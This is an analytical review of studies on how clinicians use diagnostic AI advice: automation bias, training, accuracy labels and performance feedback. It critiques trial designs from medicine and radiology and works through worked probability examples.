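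Qazi and colleagues did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones. According to the trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, they tested whether access to ChatGPT helps doctors who have already trained, so the 27.5 points measure the effect of access. In announcing the paper's publication in *Nature Health*, LUMS says the study suggests that access alone is not sufficient and that training is essential. That may be true, but the trial provides no evidence for it because every physician with access had also had the training.

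Physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi explains that these cases contained warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. If the physicians had followed the model in all the other cases, they would have beaten it overall. But they averaged less than the model, so they must have lost more points in the other cases than they gained in these. As in the US trial, nobody recorded the physicians' first judgements, so the scores don't show why they lost those points.

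Qazi and colleagues next tested the effect of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half received recommendations without errors. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the published trial.

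The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points, and probably larger for the physicians who read the flawed advice.

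*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. This is a fair reading, but it does not mean that the training failed. The trial had no untrained group, so the training could have cut the loss from 30 points to 14, left it unchanged or increased it. A further trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cannot show the effect of training either, because all 72 of its physicians had AI training and the researchers randomised a nudge.

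The 14-point difference also overstates the harm from wrong advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice was compared with correct advice, so part of the difference is the benefit of correct advice.

That part may be large. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians who were shown planted errors scored about 62% on the flawed cases. Physicians without AI averaged 43% in the earlier trial. This comparison is weak because the cases may have differed, but it does not settle whether the flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have on their own.

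Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 scored higher the second time, 26 scored lower and 94 scored the same. Students whose first answers were weakest improved the most.

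The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose score stayed the same, and Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. The ratings only weakly support this, since a student whom the chatbot misled would be correct to call it influential. The 26 students who got worse are better evidence that a lecture does not protect everyone. But the students worked on a single case, and every group had the lecture, so the exercise can't show how many students the lecture protected.

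### A tutorial on one program for lung scans

Learning a particular program's weaknesses gives radiologists more specific knowledge to apply. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) tested two tutorials for a program that marks nodules on lung CT scans and classifies each as benign or malignant. A nodule is a small spot that may be harmless or an early cancer, and it can look much like a blood vessel.

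The participants were 20 physicians from seven Dutch hospitals: 16 radiologists, a nuclear radiologist and three residents. Half took an *informative* tutorial, which used three example scans to explain the program's capabilities and common errors. The scans showed obvious cancers, spots the program had wrongly marked and nodules it had missed. The other half took a *reflective* tutorial, which added four questions about what the program could do and gave feedback on the answers. Ewals and colleagues expected radiologists to understand the program better if they had to test their own assumptions.

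Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of what the program could and could not do. Their average score on an 11-question test rose from 5.7 to 8.6, with no significant difference between the tutorials. Their stated trust in the program did not change significantly. These results fit the purpose of a tutorial fairly well, because a radiologist can learn where a program fails without trusting it more or less overall.

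Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, for a total of 140 assessments. They first worked alone, recording the nodules they found, the probability of cancer and the follow-up they advised, which ranged from no routine follow-up to further tests within three months. They then saw the program's output and could revise their answers.

| Part of the assessment | Changed after seeing the AI, out of 140 | Most common change |
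|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | More nodules (23) |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | Higher probability (24) |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | Earlier follow-up (8) |

Radiologists changed their assessments about as often after one tutorial as after the other, with no significant difference. The study had ten radiologists in each group and was planned to detect only a difference as large as 30% versus 10%, so it could have missed a moderate one. Even a clear difference would have shown only that one group followed the program more often, not that the group was better at judging when to follow it.

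Two expert radiologists decided what follow-up advice each patient should have received under clinical guidelines. By this standard, seven of the 12 changes in advice corrected wrong advice, one made correct advice wrong, and four left wrong advice wrong. The number of correct assessments therefore rose from 94 to 100.

Every scan came from a patient with lung cancer, so the ratio of seven good changes to one bad may not reflect good judgement. Ewals and colleagues acknowledge that earlier follow-up was appropriate for these patients but might not be in ordinary practice. A radiologist who simply became more cautious whenever the program marked something would have done well in this study, but would have ordered unnecessary scans for patients with harmless nodules.

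The program had also marked false nodules on four of the seven scans, and a lesson about false alarms should have helped most on those scans. Ewals and colleagues leave the question of how radiologists handle such marks to a larger study.

The radiologists also failed to correct most of their errors after seeing the AI's output. Three difficult scans accounted for 41 of their 46 wrong follow-up recommendations, and they were still wrong in 37 assessments of those scans after seeing the output. This may not be underreliance, because the program reported nodules and their likely malignancy but did not recommend follow-up. For the same reason, correct-advice uptake and wrong-advice uptake cannot be clearly calculated here.

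All 20 radiologists took a tutorial, so the study had no untutored group for comparison. It shows that a short tutorial can teach radiologists about a program, but not that this knowledge changes their decisions.

Half of the radiologists in each tutorial group also received an explanation of each classification, which listed the nodule's characteristics, such as its size and margin. These radiologists' trust in the program fell over the seven scans. While using the program, some had noticed that nodules with similar characteristics received different probabilities of cancer, which the tutorials had not taught them. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been justified. But using the program did not by itself raise anyone's score on the test of understanding. The radiologists also wanted to know more about the data behind the program, and found its predictive values,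 a measure of accuracy, hard to interpret.

### Novices who learned to read scans with AI

A proper test of training would randomise clinicians to a course or no course, record their judgements before they saw the advice, and report both kinds of uptake. No published trial appears to have done all of this. The closest is *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China who had no experience of reading scans. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable to automation bias, which makes beginners an important group to study. It recommends teaching them early about AI's limits but does not test such teaching.

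All the novices attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and CT scans, then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. In one version of the workshop, an AI outlined each nodule and displayed its probability of cancer and seven measurements, such as its volume. In the other, the same instructor taught the same cases without the AI. The novices then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. Half of the scans showed cancer, and the AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly. Those who saw the AI's output while reading the scans knew that it could be wrong.

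The first experiment randomly assigned 336 novices to four groups of 84.

| AI in the workshop | AI while reading the 30 scans | Accuracy | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 79% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 75% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83% |

The AI workshop raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for novices who read scans unaided and by 5.8 points for those who read with AI. It had an even larger effect on missed cancers. Novices who first used the AI when they started reading scans raised fewer false alarms than those who never had it, but they also missed more cancers. Those who had learned with the AI did not miss more cancers, though they were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 83.3% of the scans.

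The workshop helped only when the AI was right. On those scans, novices who had learned with AI disagreed with its classification in 15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the others. When the AI was wrong, the two groups disagreed with it about equally often (65.5% and 66.7% of cases). This is the best available sign that training can increase the use of correct advice without increasing the use of wrong advice. If the workshop had merely made novices more willing to follow the AI, they should also have followed it more often when it was wrong.

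But the novices did not record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, so skill and reliance are hard to separate. The workshop taught them to read nodules, and a better reader agrees more often with a correct AI even without seeing its output. A better reader should also reject more of the AI's mistakes, but the novices did not. They may have become both more skilled and more trusting, with the two effects cancelling out when the AI was wrong. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect an improvement, as the AI was wrong on only five scans.

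He and colleagues conclude that the workshop helped novices judge when to override the AI. They base this partly on a second analysis, which used a 95% probability of cancer as the cutoff for counting the AI's classification as malignant. With this cutoff, novices who had learned with AI disagreed with its wrong classifications in 81.2% of cases, compared with 70.5% for the others.

Under this rule, if the AI gives a 90% probability of cancer and the novice correctly agrees, the analysis treats the AI's output as a wrong "benign" and the novice as having overruled it. The number of judgements analysed implies that 13 of the 30 scans counted as AI errors, up from five. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from novices who accepted correct warnings.

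In the second experiment, with 240 other novices, one group attended a workshop that did not use AI, then read 15 scans with AI and 15 without it. With AI, they disagreed with 13.8% of its correct classifications and 75.6% of its wrong ones. On the unaided scans they scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for novices who had never had AI. Another group never read with AI but attended a workshop that displayed only the nodule and its probability of cancer. They scored 82.4% on the same unaided scans, so novices can learn from the AI's output without the detailed measurements.

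These novices rejected wrong advice far more often than the radiologists in the mammography experiment. Several differences could explain this. The novices chose between two answers, so they were more likely to be right by chance, and they had been warned that the AI made mistakes. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The novices were also competing for prize money, and may have taken more care than a clinician near the end of a long list of scans.

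He and colleagues gave every novice a lecture and a workshop, so their study compared two ways of teaching and had no untrained group. Other experiments on teaching with AI tend to measure only skill. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Residents who learned with a computer program averaged 52 points afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. These scores don't measure how the residents would respond to a wrong suggestion from AI.

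Learning from the same AI may also weaken second opinions, which are another protection against its errors. He and colleagues simulated committees of three novices who decided by majority vote. Committees of novices who had AI only in the workshop were right in 73.3% of cases, 6.4 percentage points less than if their members' mistakes had been independent. The shortfall was 5.1 points for committees of novices who had never had AI. Individual novices improved after the workshop with AI, but their remaining mistakes overlapped slightly more.

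### Practice on the AI's mistakes

Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to doubt that lectures and warnings will work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of studies on novices and experts, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough. Training that does not prevent the bias could still reduce errors.

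An experiment outside medicine suggests that experiencing an automated system's failures during training helps people catch some of its later failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses later monitored the process more closely and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and followed wrong ones just as often.

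People seem to have learned to guard against the particular kind of failure they had met. If the same holds for diagnostic AI, a radiologist who practises on fractures that the program missed will search unmarked X-rays more carefully, but may still accept the program's false marks. Her practice cases would need to include both kinds of error. This extrapolates from a very small experiment on a different task, so it justifies testing such training on clinicians but not yet expecting it to work.

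*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a suitable kind of test. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately gives people wrong AI advice, sees whether they follow it and warns those who do. In the proposed trial, at least 150 medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would have ordinary AI help. Another would have the same help plus a drill on one or two unscored questions, followed by brief feedback.

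Students who have just been misled by bad advice may also distrust good advice, so the trial would have to record their first answers and measure how often they follow each kind of advice.

It would also need many readings. In the previous section's invented example, the clinician is right and the AI wrong in only 7% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in how often clinicians adopt wrong advice, researchers would need about 200 such cases in each group. That means about 2,800 readings per group (56 clinicians reading 50 cases each), and somewhat more because one clinician's readings tend to resemble each other. Ewals and colleagues had 70 readings for each tutorial, which would include about five such cases at the same rate. Fifty students answering 50 to 100 questions each would supply 2,500 to 5,000 readings.

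## Telling clinicians how accurate the model has been

Hospitals can also show clinicians a model's track record before they see any of its advice. Reading it takes only minutes. Developers have proposed standard formats, such as the *model card*, a short document that reports how a model performed under various conditions, along with its uses and limitations. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes a *model facts label*, a similar summary for frontline clinicians. Model cards are still uncommon. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European qualitative study, reports that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers and suggests mandatory documentation, like the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

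### What a track record can contain

Descriptions of a model's accuracy usually start with its sensitivity and specificity. Both depend on the score at which the model flags a patient, so a label should state that threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies, found that a higher threshold for the program Transpara raised its specificity and lowered its sensitivity.

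*Predictive values* are closer to what a clinician wants to know when a program flags her patient. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not.

A track record can also include more detailed results. Figures by patient group might show that a program misses more cancers in dense breasts. Figures from the clinician's own hospital would show whether it works well with the scanners there. A list of known failure types might include mistaking blood vessels for nodules, as did the tutorials that Ewals and colleagues tested. Published evidence on failure types is limited, at least for mammography. Only two studies in the review reported on anything other than missed cancers and false alarms. One found no technical failures, and the other checked whether the program had marked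 the right spot.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If 1% of patients have the disease, the odds of disease before the test are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by 9, which gives 9 to 99, or a probability of 9 ÷ 108 = 8.3%. If 30% of patients have the disease, a flag raises the odds from 30 to 70 to 270 to 70, or a probability of 270 ÷ 340 = 79.4%.

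| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Flagged, with disease | Flagged, healthy | Chance of disease after a flag | Chance of disease without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 79.4% | 4.5% |

The program is 90% accurate in both settings, but a flag should worry the clinician far more in the second. A useless program can also have high accuracy, because one that never flagged anybody would be right about 99% of patients in the first setting.

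Predictive values from a research study can mislead for the same reason, because disease is often far more common in the study sample than in a clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%, and its overall accuracy implies that about a fifth of the cases were cancers. About 43% of its flags would have been correct in that set, but fewer than 2% would be correct at the 0.6% prevalence that the study assumes for ordinary screening.

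Prevalence is only a starting point, because a clinician who has examined the patient already has her own estimate of how likely the disease is. To combine that estimate with the program's flag, she has to allow for any overlap between the program's evidence and hers. She also has to know how often she is wrong, which she can learn from feedback on past cases.

Physicians often get even the first step wrong. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which physicians who were asked for a positive predictive value gave the sensitivity instead. A physician who made this mistake with the program above would think a flagged patient at a screening clinic had a 90% chance of disease, when the true chance is 8.3%.

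Their own experiment looked at how this *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a disease is, affects the use of AI advice. Forty-six laypeople judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the researchers had trained the AI on data with too many dengue cases, participants were worse at telling when to rely on it, and the AI's bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The experiment varied the model, not a description of its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a label would have helped. But a label that gave the positive predictive value at the hospital's own prevalence would at least spare clinicians the calculation.

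### Experiments with a stated accuracy

The early experiments mostly involved laypeople. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), they showed that telling people how accurate a system was could make them rely on it more. The accuracy that participants saw for themselves often had more influence than the accuracy researchers had stated.

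Knowing how accurate a model has been does not ensure that people use its advice well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been correct about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, so they apparently rejected a lot of correct advice. However, all participants were told the AI's accuracy, and they might have done worse without that information.

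Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, did vary the information they gave clinicians. They asked 420 US family physicians and internists to imagine using a tool called MedAssist to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. Half of the possible descriptions of the tool were five sentences long and explained what it did. The others added five sentences on where its developers had built it, what data they had used, and its area under the curve.

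The longer description made no significant difference to the physicians' confidence, their opinion of the tool or their decisions. The clearest sign of an effect was that confidence in the decision was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Patients may be more easily swayed. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports survey experiments in which information that a device performed well was among the strongest influences on patients' trust and willingness to use it.

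The result for decisions is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim and colleagues compared overall treatment rates, but MedAssist recommended treatment to some physicians and advised others against it. If the longer description had made all of them more likely to follow the tool, the first group would have treated more often and the second less often, and the overall rate might not have changed. The study also found no difference in how much physicians said they had relied on the tool, but people are not always good judges of this. In addition, it presented the accuracy figure together with the tool's origin and training data, and its scenarios had no correct answers to score reliance against.

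### Experiments with stated limitations

General warnings about AI seem to do little. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a total of 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms with AI suggestions, 27% of which were deliberately wrong. In one experiment, three groups first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, while a control group watched none. The videos had little effect on how far radiologists followed the suggestions, right or wrong. All four groups could also open a heatmap and a list of image features for each case, which may have weakened any effect of the videos. The videos were about medical AI in general, so even radiologists who heeded the warning could not tell from it which suggestions to doubt.

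In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how more specific information affected 418 British laypeople's trust in an AI that assessed skin lesions. Everyone learned the AI's overall accuracy. One group saw no examples of its output, and three others saw confident, unconfident and mixed examples respectively. A fifth group saw mixed examples and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Each person then rated how much they trusted 15 of its predictions.

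The type of example made no significant difference. The fifth group's ratings differed from those of the group that saw no examples, but not consistently across analyses. People's trust also did not become more accurate as they worked through the cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told in the introduction. The set of cases a person received, one of five, explained 30.6% of the variation in how far trust departed from the AI's actual performance, and the introduction explained another 3.2%. But part of that gap comes from how the measure is calculated. Someone who noticed nothing about the AI's accuracy and rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on any other. The gap was much smaller in the raw trust ratings, where the cases explained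 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%. Participants made no diagnoses of their own, so the study measured trust, not reliance.

The most informative experiment with clinicians is about treatment. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, had 32 physicians, nearly all residents or fellows, choose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, the physicians made their choice in stages:

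- They first saw the results of an invented clinical trial, which always favoured red.
- They then saw a model's prediction for that particular patient.
- Finally, they learned whether the model's training data had included similar patients, and how well it had performed when tested on outside data.

In one scenario, the trial had excluded patients like this one, and the model predicted no survival benefit from red. Twenty-three of the 32 physicians switched to blue. They then learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients either, and only three changed their choice again, although confidence fell. In another scenario, the model also predicted worse side effects from blue, so its prediction did not clearly favour either treatment, and nine physicians changed their choice after the same warning.

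Across the scenarios, physicians became more confident when the training data included patients like theirs and less confident when it did not. Hussain and colleagues take this as a sign that specific disclosures can calibrate trust. That is a reasonable reading of the confidence results, but a physician's confidence affects patients only if it changes their treatment.

Two features of the design may have weakened the warning's effect. The physicians had already followed the model when they read the warning, and people dislike reversing a decision. Hussain and colleagues suggest making clinicians review such information before they see a prediction. The warning also appeared with the model's test results, and one physician later described it in an interview as "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". Comprehension is another problem. In three scenarios the physicians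 also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's result on a matched group of patients. Their confidence rose when it had and fell when it hadn't, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check.

The patients were fictional and neither treatment was the right answer, so nobody can calculate correct-advice or wrong-advice uptake from these choices.

### What clinicians ask for

Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed 105 Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021 for *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, and 47 replied. More than half of those who had used AI in screening said they had not received enough information to review its accuracy, or were unsure whether they had. The researchers largely assumed that sensitivity and specificity were useful, and asked what else would help radiologists decide how far to trust an AI's assessments.

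| Information | Would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system keeps learning after installation | 83.0% |
| What data its developers trained it on | 76.6% |
| How they labelled that data | 74.5% |
| What in the image led to the score | 74.5% |
| What expertise the developers had | 68.1% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36.2% |

In their comments, some radiologists asked for proof that the system worked with their own mammography equipment, or wanted to try it on their own cases first. Others thought such checks should not be their job once a regulator had approved the system. One pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics behind the MR images they read every day.

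*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* put similar questions to a panel at Geneva University Hospitals. Of the 31 original members, 11 were health professionals, and the rest included patients, students and software developers. When they sorted types of information and safeguards by importance, 84% called human review of the AI's decisions essential, and 68% said the same of documented training data. Only 32% called reports on performance and bias essential, and the same share said so of concrete examples and limits. But when panel members later scored how much of each they would need before accepting an AI tool, these last two both averaged 8.1 out of 10, while training data averaged 7.6. The panel evidently wanted track records, even though most members had not called them essential.

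Training data, which both groups understandably wanted to know about, is an indirect guide to when the AI will be wrong. A radiologist who learns that few of the training images showed dense breasts still has to guess how much less accurate the AI is on such images, unless she also sees its results by breast density. Neither study measured whether people use AI better when they get the information they asked for.

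### Headline figures and wrong advice

Telling clinicians that an AI is highly accurate might make them follow it more often both when it is right and when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, gives some grounds for this worry. It found that clinicians who trusted AI more accepted more of its recommendations, and that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a chest X-ray study, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported none. The paper presumes that an AI with a better reputation would mislead them more, but the study did not test this.

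*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested the effect of a different cue, a supporting citation, on physicians using a language model. Their uptake of correct advice was 34% without a citation and 77% with one, while their uptake of wrong advice rose even more, from 8% to 65%. A citation applies only to a single answer, but like a track record, it can give a physician a reason to accept advice without checking it.

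On the other hand, specialists who know how accurate an AI is can still rely on it too little. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had learned their AI's accuracy, yet both groups gave its advice too little weight. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* suggests that knowing a model outperforms them may not be enough to change cardiologists' minds either. Without comparison groups that never learned the AI's accuracy, it is impossible to say whether knowing it had a small effect or none.

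A more detailed track record could in principle avoid the problem, because it would tell clinicians where to be careful. Return to the invented clinician who is right in 75% of cases and works with an AI that is right in 85%. In every 100 cases, they disagree in 24, of which the AI is right in 17 and she is right in 7. Suppose that her hospital has a new scanner and an old one, and that the disagreements divide like this:

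| Scanner | AI right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| New | 15 | 1 |
| Old | 2 | 6 |

If she knows only the two overall figures, she does best by always following the AI, which makes her 85% accurate. If she also knows the results by scanner, she can follow it on every image from the new scanner and overrule it on every image from the old one. She gains 15 cases and loses 1, so her accuracy is 89%. Her correct-advice uptake is 88% and her wrong-advice uptake is 14%, although she has not learned to judge any single image better.

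This works only if the AI is less accurate than the clinician on the old scanner, not just less accurate than it is on the new one. Suppose instead that the AI is right in 12 of 16 disagreements on the new scanner and in 5 of 8 on the old one. A label marking the AI as less reliable on the old scanner would be correct, but if she responded by overruling the AI there, her accuracy would fall from 85% to 83%. One of the Swedish radiologists trusted AI on easy cases but less on breast tissue that was harder to assess. That caution is justified only if the AI loses more accuracy on difficult tissue than radiologists do, so a useful breakdown has to include clinicians' results as well as the AI's.

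No published experiment appears to have randomised clinicians to see either an overall accuracy figure or a breakdown and then measured both kinds of uptake. The closest evidence is discouraging. In the myeloma scenario, only three physicians changed their choice after the warning, though physicians might have heeded a warning that came before the prediction.

Hospitals would also struggle to produce the local figures that clinicians want. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a hospital has to screen 5,000 women to find 30 cancers. If the program flags 27 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. Separate estimates for each scanner or level of breast density would be even less certain.

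## Feedback on how past decisions turned out

To decide when to defer to a diagnostic model, a clinician needs to know how often it is right, how often she is right, and which of them tends to be right when they disagree. The model's track record shows only the first. Performance feedback can show the other two, because it compares her past decisions with the AI's on the same patients.

Clinicians can receive this feedback as a summary or case by case. A summary gives overall figures for the past few months, such as the accuracy of the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician using the AI. Case-by-case feedback tells clinicians what each patient turned out to have, ideally while they still remember why they made their decision.

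A summary of how past disagreements turned out mainly changes how much weight a radiologist gives the AI overall. If she assumes she is right in most disagreements and then learns that the AI was right in 60% of them, she has good reason to defer to it more often, though she will probably also take more wrong advice. Case-by-case feedback could teach her where the AI tends to be wrong, for example if biopsies keep showing that the areas it marks in one part of the prostate are harmless. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes this as a cycle in which a person gets advice, decides, sees the result, and gradually learns when to trust the AI.

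People who get no feedback on an AI's accuracy seem to judge it by how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked laypeople to predict whether someone on a speed date would want to see the other person again. Participants first answered 20 questions that most people feel sure about, and the model's predictions matched the usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. This level of agreement affected how far participants followed the model on the next ten questions. When other participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 questions, they relied mostly on that figure. A clinician who judges an AI by agreement will trust one that makes the same mistakes she does and distrust one that could correct them, so even telling her the AI's overall accuracy might help.

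### Interns who learned whether each diagnosis was right

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested feedback after each case, without any AI. They randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. After each X-ray, one group was told whether their diagnosis was right, another was also told the correct diagnosis and how to recognise it, and the third received no feedback. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. Accuracy was 49% in the group that had received no feedback, 65% in the group told only whether they were right, and 68% in the group also given explanations.

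The interns' confidence also predicted their accuracy slightly better with feedback. It explained 5% of the variation in accuracy without feedback, 12% with simple feedback and 19% with explanations. This matters for AI advice because clinicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to rely on it. But Staal and colleagues could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own accuracy or just better at reading X-rays.

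On difficult X-rays, feedback did not bring confidence closer to accuracy, although only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult. Staal and colleagues cite the same result from an earlier experiment, *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians and AI probably disagree most often on difficult cases.

### Radiologists who saw their results beside the AI's

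Few studies have given clinicians feedback on how they use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found well-calibrated trust in 11 of 57 studies and lists performance feedback among the influences on it, along with explanations and the AI's stated confidence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such feedback more directly in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*. Eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, a task on which even experienced readers often disagree. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any tumour it suspected, and biopsies had established the correct answer for every patient.

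In the first round, each radiologist read 75 scans commit-first, giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and then having the chance to change it. At least 30 days later, they returned and saw a page of results from that round, with the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the radiologist alone, the radiologist with AI, and the AI alone. The page also showed how often the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their answer after seeing its diagnosis, and how many of those changes had been right and how many wrong. To make sure the radiologists read the page, Chen and colleagues asked them a question about the figures. The radiologists then read 100 scans AI-first, 50 of them repeats from the first round.

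| Scans | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone | Majority vote of the eight with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all 75 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Second round, all 100 | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| The 50 repeated scans, first round | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| The 50 repeated scans, second round | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The radiologists' accuracy with AI was higher in the second round, but only because the new scans were easier. On the 50 repeated scans, their accuracy was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after, and no measure of performance changed significantly.

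The radiologists sided with the AI slightly more often in the second round, in 78.4% of readings compared with 75.5% of final answers in the first round. This small difference could be due to chance. The AI was also right more often in the second round, so radiologists who judged the scans well would have agreed with it more often anyway.

Chen and colleagues cannot attribute any change to feedback, because they introduced feedback and AI-first reading at the same time and no group continued without feedback. Seeing an AI's answer first may itself make readers follow it more. The feedback could therefore have had no effect, or it could have made the radiologists more cautious and partly cancelled the effect of the new reading order. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with and without feedback under each reading order. The radiologists also recorded no judgement before seeing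 the AI's answer in the second round, so nobody can calculate how often they adopted correct and wrong advice after the feedback.

In the first round, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. The AI was right in 109 of these, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 29 of those, so their correct-advice uptake was 27%. The AI was wrong in the other 72, and they switched in 8 of those, so their wrong-advice uptake was 11%. They evidently had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they kept 80 wrong diagnoses that the AI could have corrected.

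The feedback page was poorly suited to correcting this underreliance. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the page showed the numbers of good and bad switches but not of good and bad refusals. Most switches had gone well, whereas 80 of the 144 refusals had been mistakes. Each radiologist had switched only two to seven times, so one lucky case could change how well their switches seemed to have gone. The overall figures also gave some radiologists little reason to defer. The AI had been right on 52 of the 75 scans, but one radiologist had matched that score without help and three others had come within three scans of it.

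The radiologists would have learned more from a breakdown by type of disagreement. When a radiologist suspected cancer in the first round and the AI did not, the AI was right in 82 of 101 cases. When the AI suspected cancer and the radiologist did not, the radiologist was right in 53 of 80. If the radiologists had accepted the AI's negative results and rejected its positive ones in these disagreements, their accuracy would have been 73.7%, higher than the AI's.

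But they would have caught only 68% of the cancers, compared with the 80% they actually caught with AI, so the rule would be a bad one for a cancer clinic. Its accuracy is high mainly because most of the patients had no significant cancer. Feedback that counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors could still teach clinicians to adopt it.

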